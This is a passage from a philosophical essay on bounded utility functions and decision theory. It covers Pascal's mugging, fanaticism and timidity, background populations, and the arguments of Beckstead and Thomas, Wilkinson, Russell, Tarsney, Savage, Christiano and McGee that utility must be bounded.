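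The exponential function gives nearly the same result if the 10^23 people are replaced by 300 billion and the good bet creates a trillion times as many. So although a known background population doesn't affect how the function ranks options, an uncertain one can if it is correlated with whether those options succeed. Such correlations needn't be contrived. For instance, how easily life takes hold on a planet would affect both how many people live elsewhere and whether our attempts to settle other planets succeed.

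Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory that avoids fanaticism has cases like this one, as long as "better than" is transitive and the good in question keeps its value when it occurs far away. They say modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they think the violations in these cases are too dramatic.

### Doubts about how full the world is

Uncertainty about the background population can also matter when it is unrelated to whether the agent's options succeed. Suppose the agent that would sacrifice up to 100 million lives because 10^20 people exist now gives some credence to there being only 10 billion. The mugger's credibility is still 10^(−12).

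| Credence that only 10 billion people exist | Most lives the agent would give up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 10^(−12) | 4 |
| One in a million | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 |

Each life counts for about 1/4 if the world is small, instead of 10^(−20) if it is crowded. Even a very low probability of a small world therefore dominates the calculation and makes the agent almost as cautious as if it knew the world was small. The agent is reckless with lives only if it is extraordinarily confident that the universe is crowded.

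This is a real improvement, but it depends on the agent giving weight to a scenario that it thinks almost certainly false. Beckstead and Thomas object to the same feature in a case called "Lingering doubt". The people of Utopia have good records of a long and happy past, but can't rule out that an earlier generation forged them. They can either benefit everyone alive if the records are true, or benefit a few people if the records are false. Suppose the records show 10^20 good past lives, the present population is 10 billion, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that a forger invented nearly all of those past lives. A benefit worth 10 billion additional lives if the records are true has an expected value of 10^(−10). A benefit worth one additional life if they are false has an expected value of 2.5 × 10^(−7), so the agent prefers it by a factor of 2,500.

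A mugger can exploit this by attacking the agent's beliefs about what it already has. Benya described such a mugger in a December 2012 LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging for bounded utility functions*. The post uses a utility function with a limit of 100 that values years of life instead of numbers of people. A billion years of fun are worth 80, a googol years (10^100) are worth 99, and 4^^^^4 years are worth 100 minus a minute amount. An agent with this function ignores ordinary muggers. But suppose it has already lived for 4^^^^4 years when someone tells it that these memories come from a simulation, that it is really only a billion years old, and that for five dollars he will extend its life to a googol years. He is surely lying, but if he isn't, paying gains the agent 19 units. If its memories are real, it is already so close to 100 that nothing else it could do with five dollars would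 gain more than a minute amount, so it pays.

The threshold c/R from earlier assumed that the agent knows its present utility. If the mugger's story describes a different present, R must be the value that would remain to be gained if the story were true. Consider an agent that believes 10^20 people exist and would lose the equivalent of 0.001 lives by paying the mugger. If the mugger only offers to create more people, the threshold is 10^(−23). If he claims that all but 10 billion of the existing people are an illusion and offers to create a real population of 10^15, the threshold falls to about 2 × 10^(−33). For the exponential agent, it falls to about 10^(−4.3 billion), far below the weight that Solomonoff's method gives to a story a million bits long. The bound still sets a threshold, but when the agent believes so many people already exist, it gives no practical protection against a mugger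 who tells the right story.

One commenter proposed counting only future years, so that 100 units are always at stake. Another replied that an agent able to modify itself wouldn't keep such a utility function, since by its present values it would do better if its future self didn't reset the scale. Another suggestion was to spread value over many scales of lifespan. Benya replied that people in a universe of size 3^^^3 would then devote almost all their resources to trying to break out of a simulation they had no sign of being in, and only a minute fraction to having fun. Benya was inclined to accept this, since even that fraction would be enormous by present standards.

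### The Indus Valley

Archaeologists know less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt, because they started excavating its key sites much later. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses this ignorance in his "Indology" argument, which argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism but ignores a known background will make inconsistent judgments about an unknown one.

Suppose the agent can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1.4 million. The choice gives no information about the Indus Valley. The agent has a best estimate of the number of good lives there minus the number of bad ones, but it could be wrong by millions in either direction. The probability of an error falls by one part in two million each time the error grows by one.

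For any target total of good lives minus bad ones, the certain rescue makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if the background falls exactly one life short. The gamble, if it succeeds, makes the difference whenever the background falls short by one to 1.4 million lives. With uncertainty this wide, a shortfall in that range is always more than a million times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one. So whatever the target, the gamble is more likely than the certain rescue to reach it, which makes the gamble better by stochastic dominance.

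But suppose the agent would choose the certain rescue whatever the figure for the Indus Valley turned out to be. It then knows in advance what it would decide after years of research, yet it decides the opposite today. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

An agent with a bounded function of the total avoids the inconsistency because its choice depends on the background total. Suppose its utility levels off at 1,000 in both directions. If it knows that existing good and bad lives cancel out, it saves the one life. If it knows that there are two million more bad lives than good, it takes the gamble, since success would raise its utility by much more than a million times what saving one life would. It also takes the gamble when it doesn't know the background total, as stochastic dominance requires. So although a bound of 1,000 seemed low enough to rule out bets at one in a million,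 it doesn't rule them out for an agent who is uncertain enough about the rest of the world. This result depends on bad lives, because if the total couldn't fall below some minimum, only the certain rescue would be sure to exceed that minimum, and the gamble would no longer be more likely to reach every target.

### Russell's reply

Russell argues that separability is too strong to support fanaticism, because it conflicts with stochastic dominance. The simplest illustration is Wilkinson's. A St Petersburg game pays 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. In option H, the agent plays this game if a separate fair coin lands heads and gets nothing otherwise. In option T, it plays if the coin lands tails. The options are equally good. Now let a distant galaxy contain whatever H would produce:

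| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the agent chooses H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |
| Total if the agent chooses T | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ... |

Separability implies that the totals are still equally good, but stochastic dominance implies that choosing T is better. So if only the number of lives matters, we have to give up one of the principles. Russell would keep stochastic dominance, and concludes that we should be much less confident in our intuitions about distant galaxies, including those behind Beckstead and Thomas's argument. That seems right, but separability could fail for infinite lotteries and still hold for the good bet and the long shot above, which have only finitely many outcomes. Russell leaves open whether anything could justify separability for finite lotteries without justifying it in general.

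The Indology argument has a different weakness. It relies on the principle that if one option wouldn't be better than another under any answer to some question, then it isn't better before we know the answer. Together with stochastic dominance, this principle rules out fanaticism. A fanatic must accept that some lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes, all finite, are better than any prize they could yield. Take two such lotteries, run independently, and make the prizes in the second slightly larger. Whatever prize the second yields will be worse than the still unplayed first lottery, so the principle implies that the second lottery isn't better. But stochastic dominance implies that it is better, because its prizes are larger. The premises of the Indology argument are therefore inconsistent, and its own principle favours a bounded utility function. Russell doesn't think this settles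 the matter, since an agent with such a function must still let the background make a difference or deny that gains in one place can always compensate for losses in another.

Wilkinson accepts that both arguments fail as stated and offers a narrower principle, that a background should make no difference if it is statistically independent of the options. Events in ancient Egypt, for example, are presumably independent of anything we do now. The clash over H and T disappears because H is perfectly correlated with itself, so the principle does not apply. Wilkinson prefers this to a principle limited to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, which would still allow today's choices to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

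The narrower principle is hard to justify without bringing back the general one. Wilkinson's most modest defence is that we should respect the Egyptology intuition wherever we can without giving up stochastic dominance or transitivity. A further suggestion is that, whatever the agent learned about an independent background, it would face the same two options shifted by a constant, so it would be making the same comparison each time. The two lotteries that cause problems for the Indology argument don't have this structure.

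The narrower principle is plausible, but combined with stochastic dominance it implies fanaticism and also nearly every strict preference of an agent who maximises expected value. Someone who accepted the principle and stochastic dominance would have to choose a 40 percent chance of creating a trillion people over creating 10 billion for certain.

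## Passing up large gains and discounting further victims

An agent whose utility levels off prefers creating 10 billion people for certain to a 40 percent chance of creating a trillion. Many people would choose the same way, because the gamble will probably create nobody. But the agent also turns down gambles that will almost certainly pay off. Once the possible gain is large enough, it won't give up even a thousandth of its chance of success for a larger gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They prove that anyone who avoids both timidity and fanaticism must reject transitivity, the principle that if A beats B, and B beats C, A must also beat C.

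### Ten times the lives at slightly worse odds

Their main example is the devil who offers a dying person longer and longer lives at slightly worse odds. *Summary*, Francis's short account of their paper, replaces the years with other people's lives. Suppose a rescuer can save 10 billion people for certain, but can swap this for a 99.9 percent chance of saving 100 billion. Each further swap multiplies the number of lives by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of lives saved grows almost tenfold every time. If each swap is an improvement, transitivity implies that any number of swaps is better than none. But after 36,823 swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below 10^(−16), and after 50,000 it is about 2 × 10^(−22), so a rescuer who could have saved 10 billion people will almost certainly save nobody.

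The proof doesn't depend on these figures. A theory is timid if, however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no larger payoff would compensate. If a theory isn't timid, then under some definition, a large enough payoff can compensate for any slight drop. We can therefore start with any good outcome and repeatedly lower the probability slightly, raising the payoff enough each time to make the new gamble better than the last. A finite number of drops reaches any probability above zero, so by transitivity the final gamble is better than the original outcome, which makes the theory fanatical.

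Beckstead and Thomas prevent the drops from becoming ever smaller and never getting below, say, one half. They require that the probabilities close to one half include some on either side of it, so one drop can land on one half and the next can go below it.

Wilkinson accepts the end of the chain, arguing that fanaticism is better than what its opponents must believe. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* starts from the opposite judgment, that pursuing tiny probabilities of enormous value over moderate sure things seems problematically fanatical. Someone who rejects transitivity could approve of every swap and still reject the result, but this has a practical drawback, which Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) illustrates.

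This earlier chain of trades develops an argument by Wei Dai. A customer has an 80 percent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within an hour. Each trade turns a lifespan of L years into one of 10^L years and multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999. The customer pays a penny for the first trade and gets the rest free. After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of survival is 1 in 10^1,000, and the horrified customer pays another penny to get the original gamble back. The customer has then lost two cents and would find the same offers just as attractive as before. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it fair to become more confident in rejecting it after seeing the alternatives.

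The lifespans in Yudkowsky's version grow so fast because an agent with the logarithmic function would stop accepting tenfold increases after about a thousand swaps, when another factor of 10 adds less than a thousandth to its utility. This agent isn't timid, because it would still accept a large enough increase, such as a new lifespan of 10 raised to the power of the old one. Among agents who maximise expected utility, only those whose utility has an upper limit are timid about gains, because without a limit a large enough payoff can make up for any drop in probability.

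### Where a bounded agent stops

Suppose the rescuer has an exponential utility function, B(1 − e^(−n/N)) for n lives saved, where B is the upper limit on utility and N is 10 billion.

| Swaps | Lives saved | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 1 | 0.6321B |
| 1 | 100 billion | 0.999 | 0.9990B |
| 2 | 1 trillion | 0.998 | 0.9980B |
| 3 | 10 trillion | 0.997 | 0.9970B |
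| 50,000 | 10^50,010 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 2 × 10^(−22) × B |

The rescuer makes the first swap and refuses the second. Saving 100 billion people already brings utility within 0.005 percent of its limit, B, so saving more could add at most 0.00005B, while the drop in probability lowers expected utility by about 0.001B. The rescuer would also refuse a 99.8 percent chance of saving 3^^^3 people.

If the devil reduces the probability by only a millionth each time, the rescuer makes one more swap and then stops. In general, when a swap reduces the probability by a fraction d, the rescuer refuses every larger payoff once they hope to save at least N × ln(1/d) lives. That threshold is 69 billion lives if d is a thousandth and 138 billion if d is a millionth.

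If the function approaches its limit more slowly, the rescuer refuses later in the chain. With the function that levels off, B × n/(N + n), the rescuer makes three swaps before stopping, with a 99.7 percent chance of saving 10 trillion people. With an even slower function, B × L/(1 + L), where L is the base-10 logarithm of 1 + n/N, the rescuer makes 31 swaps and then has a 97 percent chance of saving 10^31 × N people. The rescuer refuses the next tenfold increase but would still accept a much larger one. Once the number reaches about 10^999 × N, the rescuer would refuse to swap again for any increase.

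Any bounded utility function leads an agent to refuse some large gains that would come at a slightly lower probability. If an agent has a chance at an outcome worth 99.9 percent of the maximum utility, it can't benefit from swapping it for any other outcome, however large the gain, if the swap lowers the probability by a thousandth.

A slower approach to the limit also has a drawback. Since the total value is fixed, a function that leaves more of it for astronomical numbers of lives must give less to populations of about the present size. Suppose the three functions have the same limit, 10 billion, and all value the next life at 1. They then give the same threshold probability for paying a mugger, but the first 10 billion lives are worth 6.3 billion under the exponential function, 5 billion under the one that levels off and only 3.4 billion under the one that uses logarithms.

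### Whether stopping is unreasonable

Stopping early can look sensible. As *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out, the dying person could have had ten billion happy years with a probability above 0.99. In the rescue case, the second swap doubles the chance of saving nobody, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, and someone who already expects to save 100 billion people might reasonably hesitate to take that extra risk.

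But the risk looks different to the people concerned. The second swap lowers the chance of survival for 100 billion people from 99.9 to 99.8 percent and raises it for 900 billion others from zero to 99.8 percent. It is hard to explain to the 900 billion why the tenth of a percentage point matters more, particularly if the only reason is that the first group already has so many people.

Francis therefore finds timidity much harder to accept when we choose for others than when we choose for ourselves. Beckstead and Thomas allow that extra years of one's own life might have bounded value, though they doubt it, and find the idea less plausible for other goods. Doubts about enormous lifespans may also have little to do with limits on value. One commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* imagines asking for permission to die if life becomes unbearable, and learning that the offer excludes this. That worry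 is about whether all those years would be good, and it doesn't arise when we consider saving a trillion ordinary lives.

A defender might say that even a slight drop in the chance of an enormous benefit is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer that timid agents are just as unwilling to accept slight drops when the benefit was already unlikely. They imagine a raffle with a 10 percent chance of winning, in which the winning ticket triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An improved mechanism would save 10,000, but in one winning case out of a hundred it would fail and save only 999. The next version would save 100,000, or 998 if it failed. Each further version multiplies the lives saved by ten and saves one fewer if it fails, so each seems much better than the last. After a thousand improvements, there is a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and the mechanism saves nobody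 if it fails. Anyone who approves of every improvement has accepted that a large enough benefit can make up for a drop from 10 to 9.9 percent.

The exponential agent stops accepting improvements early if the numbers are large enough. Suppose the original mechanism would save 100 billion people. The agent accepts the first improvement, to a trillion, but refuses the second, to 10 trillion. The 9 trillion additional lives would add less than 10^(−34) to its expected utility, whereas losing one more person in the unlikely event of a failure would subtract about 4.5 × 10^(−8). An agent with one of the slower functions would accept this improvement and refuse a later one.

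This is a more serious objection than the original chain because the agent can't appeal to the danger of losing everything. Even if the mechanism fails, the agent still saves all but two of the original 100 billion. On the other hand, anyone who rejects the end of the chain has to, as Yudkowsky's salesman tells his customer, "refuse some particular step along the way." One commenter on the post recommends choosing that step at random, arguing that our motivations don't form a consistent whole. A bounded function at least gives a reason for stopping at one step and not another, though that reason is only as good as the one for choosing that value of N.

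### Small risks to what is already secure

An agent that won't gamble with a large gain will also sacrifice a lot to protect it. Suppose 10 trillion people will live unless a one-in-a-million accident kills them all. The exponential agent would rather have a trillion survivors for certain, so it would sacrifice 9 trillion people to remove the risk. An agent that values lives linearly would sacrifice at most 10 million.

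Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, applies this point to human extinction. Suppose humanity is unlikely to go extinct soon and will otherwise have a very good future. Saving one more life will then probably improve a world that is already close to the upper limit, so it adds very little expected utility. A bounded agent may therefore prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving the life. Many people who dislike fanaticism would object to this kind of choice.

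They might hope for a rule on which some sure improvement always outweighs a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake. Tarsney proves that such a rule produces circular preferences. Suppose a lottery has a million equally likely tickets, and a million people survive whichever ticket comes up. The first step adds one survivor to every ticket but takes a million away from ticket 1. The second adds another survivor to every ticket but takes a million away from ticket 2, and so on through all the tickets. Each step combines a sure improvement of one life with a one-in-a-million chance of a much worse outcome. If one life is a large enough improvement and one in a million a small enough probability, every step counts as better under the rule. But after a million steps, each ticket has gained and lost a million survivors, so the final lottery is identical to the first.

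An agent that values survivors linearly is indifferent at every step, because the expected number of survivors never changes. An agent whose utility levels off refuses the first step, because it won't accept even a one-in-a-million risk of losing nearly everyone to save one more person. This agent therefore avoids the circle only because it takes some small probabilities seriously.

Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks, including those of an agent with a bounded utility function, but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, timidity about gains is permissible, but that doesn't make it attractive. Defenders of bounded utility must also claim less for it, since a bound keeps the agent from chasing long shots at vast gains but not from giving up a great deal to avoid improbable dangers.

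### When further victims hardly count

An agent needs a lower limit on utility to resist threats, and near that limit additional victims make almost no difference. Suppose utility falls towards −B as the number of victims rises, following the mirror image of the exponential curve. The agent then prefers a 63 percent chance of a trillion deaths to the certainty of 10 billion. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. They argue that further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad just because there have already been many.

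The agent may even want to raise the stakes of a terrible gamble. Suppose a fair coin will give the agent one happy day if it lands heads, and condemn everyone to a trillion days of torture if it lands tails. The agent can change the terms so that heads brings two happy days and tails brings vastly longer torture. If the original punishment already takes utility almost to its lower limit, the longer one can lower it only slightly further. The extra happy day counts in full, because it comes only if the coin lands heads and nothing terrible has happened. The agent therefore accepts the new terms.

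If tails already kills at least the number of people shown in the table, the agent would accept any number of further deaths on tails in return for the benefit on heads. N and B are both 10 billion.

| Benefit if the coin lands heads | Exponential | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| A million lives saved | 92 billion deaths | 100 trillion deaths |
| One life saved | 230 billion | 10^20 |
| Five dollars, worth 0.001 lives | 299 billion | 10^23 |

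As with gains, a slower approach to the limit moves the problem to considerably larger numbers. If a trillion people would already die on tails, the exponential agent would let that number rise to 3^^^3 in exchange for a trivial benefit on heads. The agent whose utility levels off more slowly would require a benefit worth about 99 million lives, which is not trivial but is still far too little compensation for 3^^^3 deaths.

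The objection is even stronger when the victims already exist. Suppose there are 3^^^3 people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will all die. The exponential agent would kill all but 100 billion of them to remove the risk. Surely the survival of 100 billion people doesn't make it acceptable to kill the rest.

This agent, unlike one with a hard cap, always regards the deaths as at least slightly bad, so it wouldn't kill anyone for no benefit. This is only part of the answer, and it is not very reassuring, since a tiny benefit could be enough.

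A better answer is a moral rule against killing that doesn't depend on the ranking of outcomes. The rule would forbid the agent to kill the 3^^^3 people even if their deaths hardly affected its utility. But it wouldn't help if the agent had to choose which of two groups to rescue, because neither option involves killing. The agent would still rank saving 100 billion people for certain above a 99.9 percent chance of saving 3^^^3. A defender who also rejects that ranking can't keep this utility function.

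### Why a defender might accept this

The devil's chain gives the defender a better argument when it concerns losses. Suppose 100 billion people will certainly die, and each swap multiplies the number of victims by 10 and the probability by 0.999. The exponential agent accepts every swap. Each swap seems monstrous on its own, since it adds an immense number of victims in return for a slightly lower chance that anyone dies. But after 50,000 swaps, that chance is about 2 × 10^(−22). Someone who thinks that every swap makes things worse must, by transitivity, prefer the certain deaths of 100 billion people to a remote chance of a larger catastrophe.

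Refusing to pay the original mugger involves the same attitude. The agent accepts a tiny chance of 3^^^^3 deaths to keep five dollars. Near-indifference to further victims allows a bounded agent to do this, just as near-indifference to further beneficiaries allows it to refuse Bostrom's mugger. A critic who wants an expected utility maximiser to refuse a threat at a fixed credence, however many deaths it involves, can't also demand that further victims always count in full.

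Defenders may add that our intuitions about such numbers are unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas note that we can hardly comprehend payoffs that grow without limit, and that in any realistic case we would start to wonder whether somebody was tricking us or we were hallucinating. But they suggest this as a possible way to explain away the intuition against fanaticism. If we distrust our reactions to enormous numbers, we should distrust both the feeling that the last gamble in the chain is foolish and the feeling that refusing the next swap is timid.

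The simplicity of linear valuation could then decide the matter. *Against being fanatical* replies that simplicity has only limited weight, and that we should revise principles and considered judgments together until they fit. This method is reasonable, but it requires some judgments that we trust. The exponential function's verdicts become objectionable at a few hundred billion deaths, which is less than 40 times the present population and not too many to think about. The function that levels off more slowly gives similar verdicts only at numbers like 10^20, where the appeal to weak intuitions is more convincing. A defender therefore has good reason to prefer the slower function, even though it lets the background population affect more choices.

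Another response is to limit what morality can demand, rather than change how options are valued. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which develops a way to compare infinite outcomes, notes that fanaticism also arises in finite cases, and its best guess is that the solution lies in "limits on how demanding morality can be". Such limits could explain why nobody is obliged to hand over a wallet, or a lifetime's savings, for a minute chance of doing immense good. But the swaps require no sacrifice from the rescuer, since all the gains and losses fall on other people. A limit on what morality can demand also doesn't determine whether the next swap is better. Beckstead and Thomas's argument is about which option is better, and it doesn't assume that people must always choose that option.

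*Some thoughts on fanaticism* instead proposes ignoring each tiny drop in probability until the drops add up to something noticeable, and refusing all further swaps once the total probability falls below a threshold. This too means turning down a slightly less likely payoff, however much larger it is. One reply to *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that a fanatic is more likely than a bounded agent to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another. It concedes that "either way, you're losing something," since avoiding such choices may conflict with other things we want from a theory.

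A critic who accepts passing up large gains but objects to discounting further victims could keep the upper limit on utility and drop the lower one. The agent would then refuse every sufficiently improbable promise and give each additional death its full weight. But a mugger could get the five dollars by threatening enough deaths.

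## Arguments that utility must be bounded, and doubt about them

Wanting to refuse muggers is a weak reason to accept timidity and near-indifference to further victims. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust the intuition that paying for a tiny chance of a huge reward is foolish, because people respond so poorly to large numbers. In one experiment, people asked about saving 20,000 birds would pay no more than people asked about saving 2,000. The case for a bound would be stronger if an agent with unbounded utility had to violate a principle of rational choice unrelated to muggers.

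### A gamble better than all its prizes

Most arguments that utility must be bounded use the St Petersburg gamble, here played for dollars instead of lives. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each further toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8, and so on), so the total is infinite.

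Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally. A version of the gamble that pays nothing after the nth toss is worth n dollars to her. The full gamble is better than every shortened version, so she values a ticket for it above any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so she values it above every prize it could pay.

Any utility function without an upper limit allows such a gamble, even one that grows as slowly as a logarithm, because the organiser can always make the next prize large enough to double the utility of the last. A bounded function doesn't allow it. For example, if the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on lives, an agent whose utility levels off at 10 billion lives values the gamble about as much as saving 33 people for certain.

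Lin owns ticket A, and a stranger across town offers her $100 to swap it for ticket B, which is for a separate gamble of the same kind. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would get by swapping, so she goes home without swapping. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so her preferences guarantee that she ends up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

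Lin loses money even if she foresees the swap. Suppose the stranger will visit her instead, tell her what A has paid and offer to swap it for B if she adds $100. Lin knows that she will accept the offer, whatever A has paid. Before the visit she thinks the swap is a bad deal, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting, although she could have kept the money by attending and declining the swap.

Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has a finite or countably infinite list of possible answers, each with a positive probability. If one option would be at least as good as another whatever the answer, and better given some answer, the principle implies that it is better before the answer is known. The statistician Leonard Savage made the version for finitely many answers a central part of decision theory. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual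 reasons for accepting his version don't depend on the number of answers. People who violate either version can choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, pay to avoid free information, and reject advice from a better-informed friend who shares their values. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary, since people looking out of a window don't have a finite list of everything they might see.

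An agent with a bounded utility function doesn't have Lin's problem. If it values ticket A at 33 lives, it will keep A if it learns that B will save 16 and swap if it learns that B will save 64. It has a reason to find out how many lives B will save because the answer could improve its choice.

One reply, in the discussion of *Why I'm a fanatic*, is that an infinite list of numbers can have an average greater than any number on the list, so it is unsurprising that every result of the gamble is disappointing. This explains why Lin is always disappointed but doesn't give her a good reason to spend $50 on a pointless trip.

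### Savage's seventh axiom

The axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the best-known foundation for expected utility theory, don't require utility to be bounded. They imply that an agent can rank any two gambles, that the ranking is transitive, that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportions doesn't reverse their order, and that no gamble is infinitely better than another. An agent that values every additional person equally can satisfy all the axioms, because the expected utility of a gamble with finitely many possible outcomes is always finite.

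Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers more gambles. It starts from preferences between acts, where an act specifies an outcome for every possible state of the world, and derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from them. Savage added a seventh axiom, P7, to extend the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. It implies that if act f is at least as good as every outcome act g could have, then f is at least as good as g. Likewise, if every outcome g could have is at least as good as f, then g is at least as good as f.

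P7 conflicts with unbounded utility, though it looks harmless. Let f be Lin's ticket, and let g be the same ticket with a prize of $3 instead of $2 if the first toss lands heads. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that g is better than f, because g pays more in one case and the same in all the others. But f is better than any finite sum, so it is better than every possible outcome of g. P7 then implies that f is at least as good as g, which contradicts g being better than f.

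Under Savage's other axioms, an agent cannot avoid the contradiction by refusing to consider such tickets. P6 implies that the states of the world can be divided finely enough to produce the required probabilities, and the agent must rank every act. If utility had no upper limit, one of these acts would be a St Petersburg gamble. A similar argument with losses shows that utility must have a lower limit.

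Savage didn't intend this result. According to *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993), Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered it later, and Savage added a footnote about it to the second edition of his book in 1972. Someone who thinks utility is obviously unbounded can therefore treat the result as evidence that the axioms are too strong.

Dropping P7 isn't attractive, because the remaining axioms would no longer ensure that preferences between acts with infinitely many outcomes follow expected utility. Wakker instead blames completeness, the requirement that the agent can rank every pair of acts. His version keeps Savage's other axioms but applies them to a smaller set of acts. It adds a condition called truncation-continuity, which in effect requires that capping an act's best and worst outcomes at sufficiently extreme levels changes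 the act's value as little as we like. The St Petersburg gamble fails this condition, because any cap on its prizes turns an infinite expected utility into a finite one. The earlier case, in which an agent gains a unit of utility for every planet, meets it because the expected utility is finite even though the agent's utility has no upper limit.

A different repair starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes and admits other acts only as limits of these. This allows the St Petersburg gamble and gives it infinite utility. But a version that pays $1 more in every outcome also has infinite utility, so the agent is indifferent between the two despite the certain gain. The sure-thing principle therefore fails for some infinite gambles.

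These repairs show that someone can keep most of Savage's theory without accepting a bound. They are less useful to an agent facing a mugger, because Wakker's theory applies only when expected utilities are finite. Under de Blanc's assumptions about probability, expected utilities don't exist for an agent with an unbounded utility function, so it couldn't rank the acts available to it. It could avoid this if its probabilities fell quickly enough as the stakes rose, but then it would already have a reply to the mugger.

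### Christiano's impossible lotteries

The computer scientist Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* and in later work with weaker assumptions. His results don't require utilities to be real numbers, so they apply even if an agent uses some exotic kind of infinite number.

One of the later results concerns an agent whose utility is unbounded in both directions. Using ordinary numbers for illustration, suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the agent receives the following:

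| First heads on toss | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −14 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −62 |

The table continues in the same way. Suppose the agent groups toss 1 with toss 2, toss 3 with toss 4, and so on. In each pair, the first result is twice as likely as the second, so the average utility is 0. In the second pair, for example, it is 2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 14 = 0. The whole lottery therefore seems no better than a certain 0. But if the agent keeps toss 1 by itself and groups toss 2 with toss 3, toss 4 with toss 5, and so on, every group has an average utility of 1. The lottery then seems at least as good as a certain 1. By transitivity, a certain 0 would be at least as good as a certain 1.

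Besides transitivity, this argument needs only the principle that if every part of a lottery is at least as good as a given outcome, then so is the whole lottery, and the same principle for "no better than". If utility is unbounded in both directions, there are prizes and penalties large enough to fill the table.

Christiano also has a result for an agent whose utility is unbounded only above. He constructs a lottery L that is the same as a three-quarters chance of another lottery, M, and a one-quarter chance of a poor outcome. Because the prizes grow without limit, replacing L's prizes with others that are no better can turn L into M, so L is at least as good as M. The agent must therefore consider a three-quarters chance of M to be at least as good as M for certain. Someone could accept this by treating all infinitely valuable lotteries as equally good, but then a one-in-a-million chance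 of such a lottery would be as good as getting it for certain.

A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* objects that the problem again comes from probabilities that don't fall fast enough. If an agent with unbounded utility excludes lotteries with such probabilities, it can still mix any finite number of the remaining lotteries, or update its probabilities on new evidence, without creating one it has excluded. Christiano's proofs need lotteries with infinitely many parts, and the commenter would allow only some of these.

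This position is consistent, but it makes the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent can rank every prize in the table above and understands the rules of the game, yet has no view about whether playing is better than not playing. That may be acceptable if the game is only a curiosity, but it is harder to accept in someone who takes seriously a stranger's claim that they can deliver any finite number of people.

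### McGee's infinite series of bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable to an agent but together guarantee a loss. In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee constructs one against any agent with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents a version, with payoffs in units of utility, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands tails.

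| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected gain, but an agent that takes all of them loses 1 unit whatever happens. For example, if tails first comes on toss 3, the agent gains 21 from bet 3 and loses 22 on bet 4, and the other bets pay nothing. An agent that stops after four bets has a good gamble, with a 1/16 chance of winning 45 and a 7/8 chance of losing 1. Each further bet cancels the previous large prize and offers a larger, less likely one.

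A bound on utility ends the series of bets. If an agent can gain at most 10 billion units, no prize is large enough for bet 32. The agent can take the first 31 bets, which together make a favourable gamble.

Arntzenius and colleagues deny that the agent must take every bet just because each is favourable. They compare the case to "Satan's Apple", in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she must leave.

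If Eve makes all her choices at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces. No set is best, since she can always improve a finite set by adding another piece, but many sets are better than taking everything. McGee's agent should likewise take a large finite number of bets. If the offers come one after another, an agent that can't commit to stopping may keep accepting until it has taken them all. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute this to its inability to bind itself, not to a lack of rationality.

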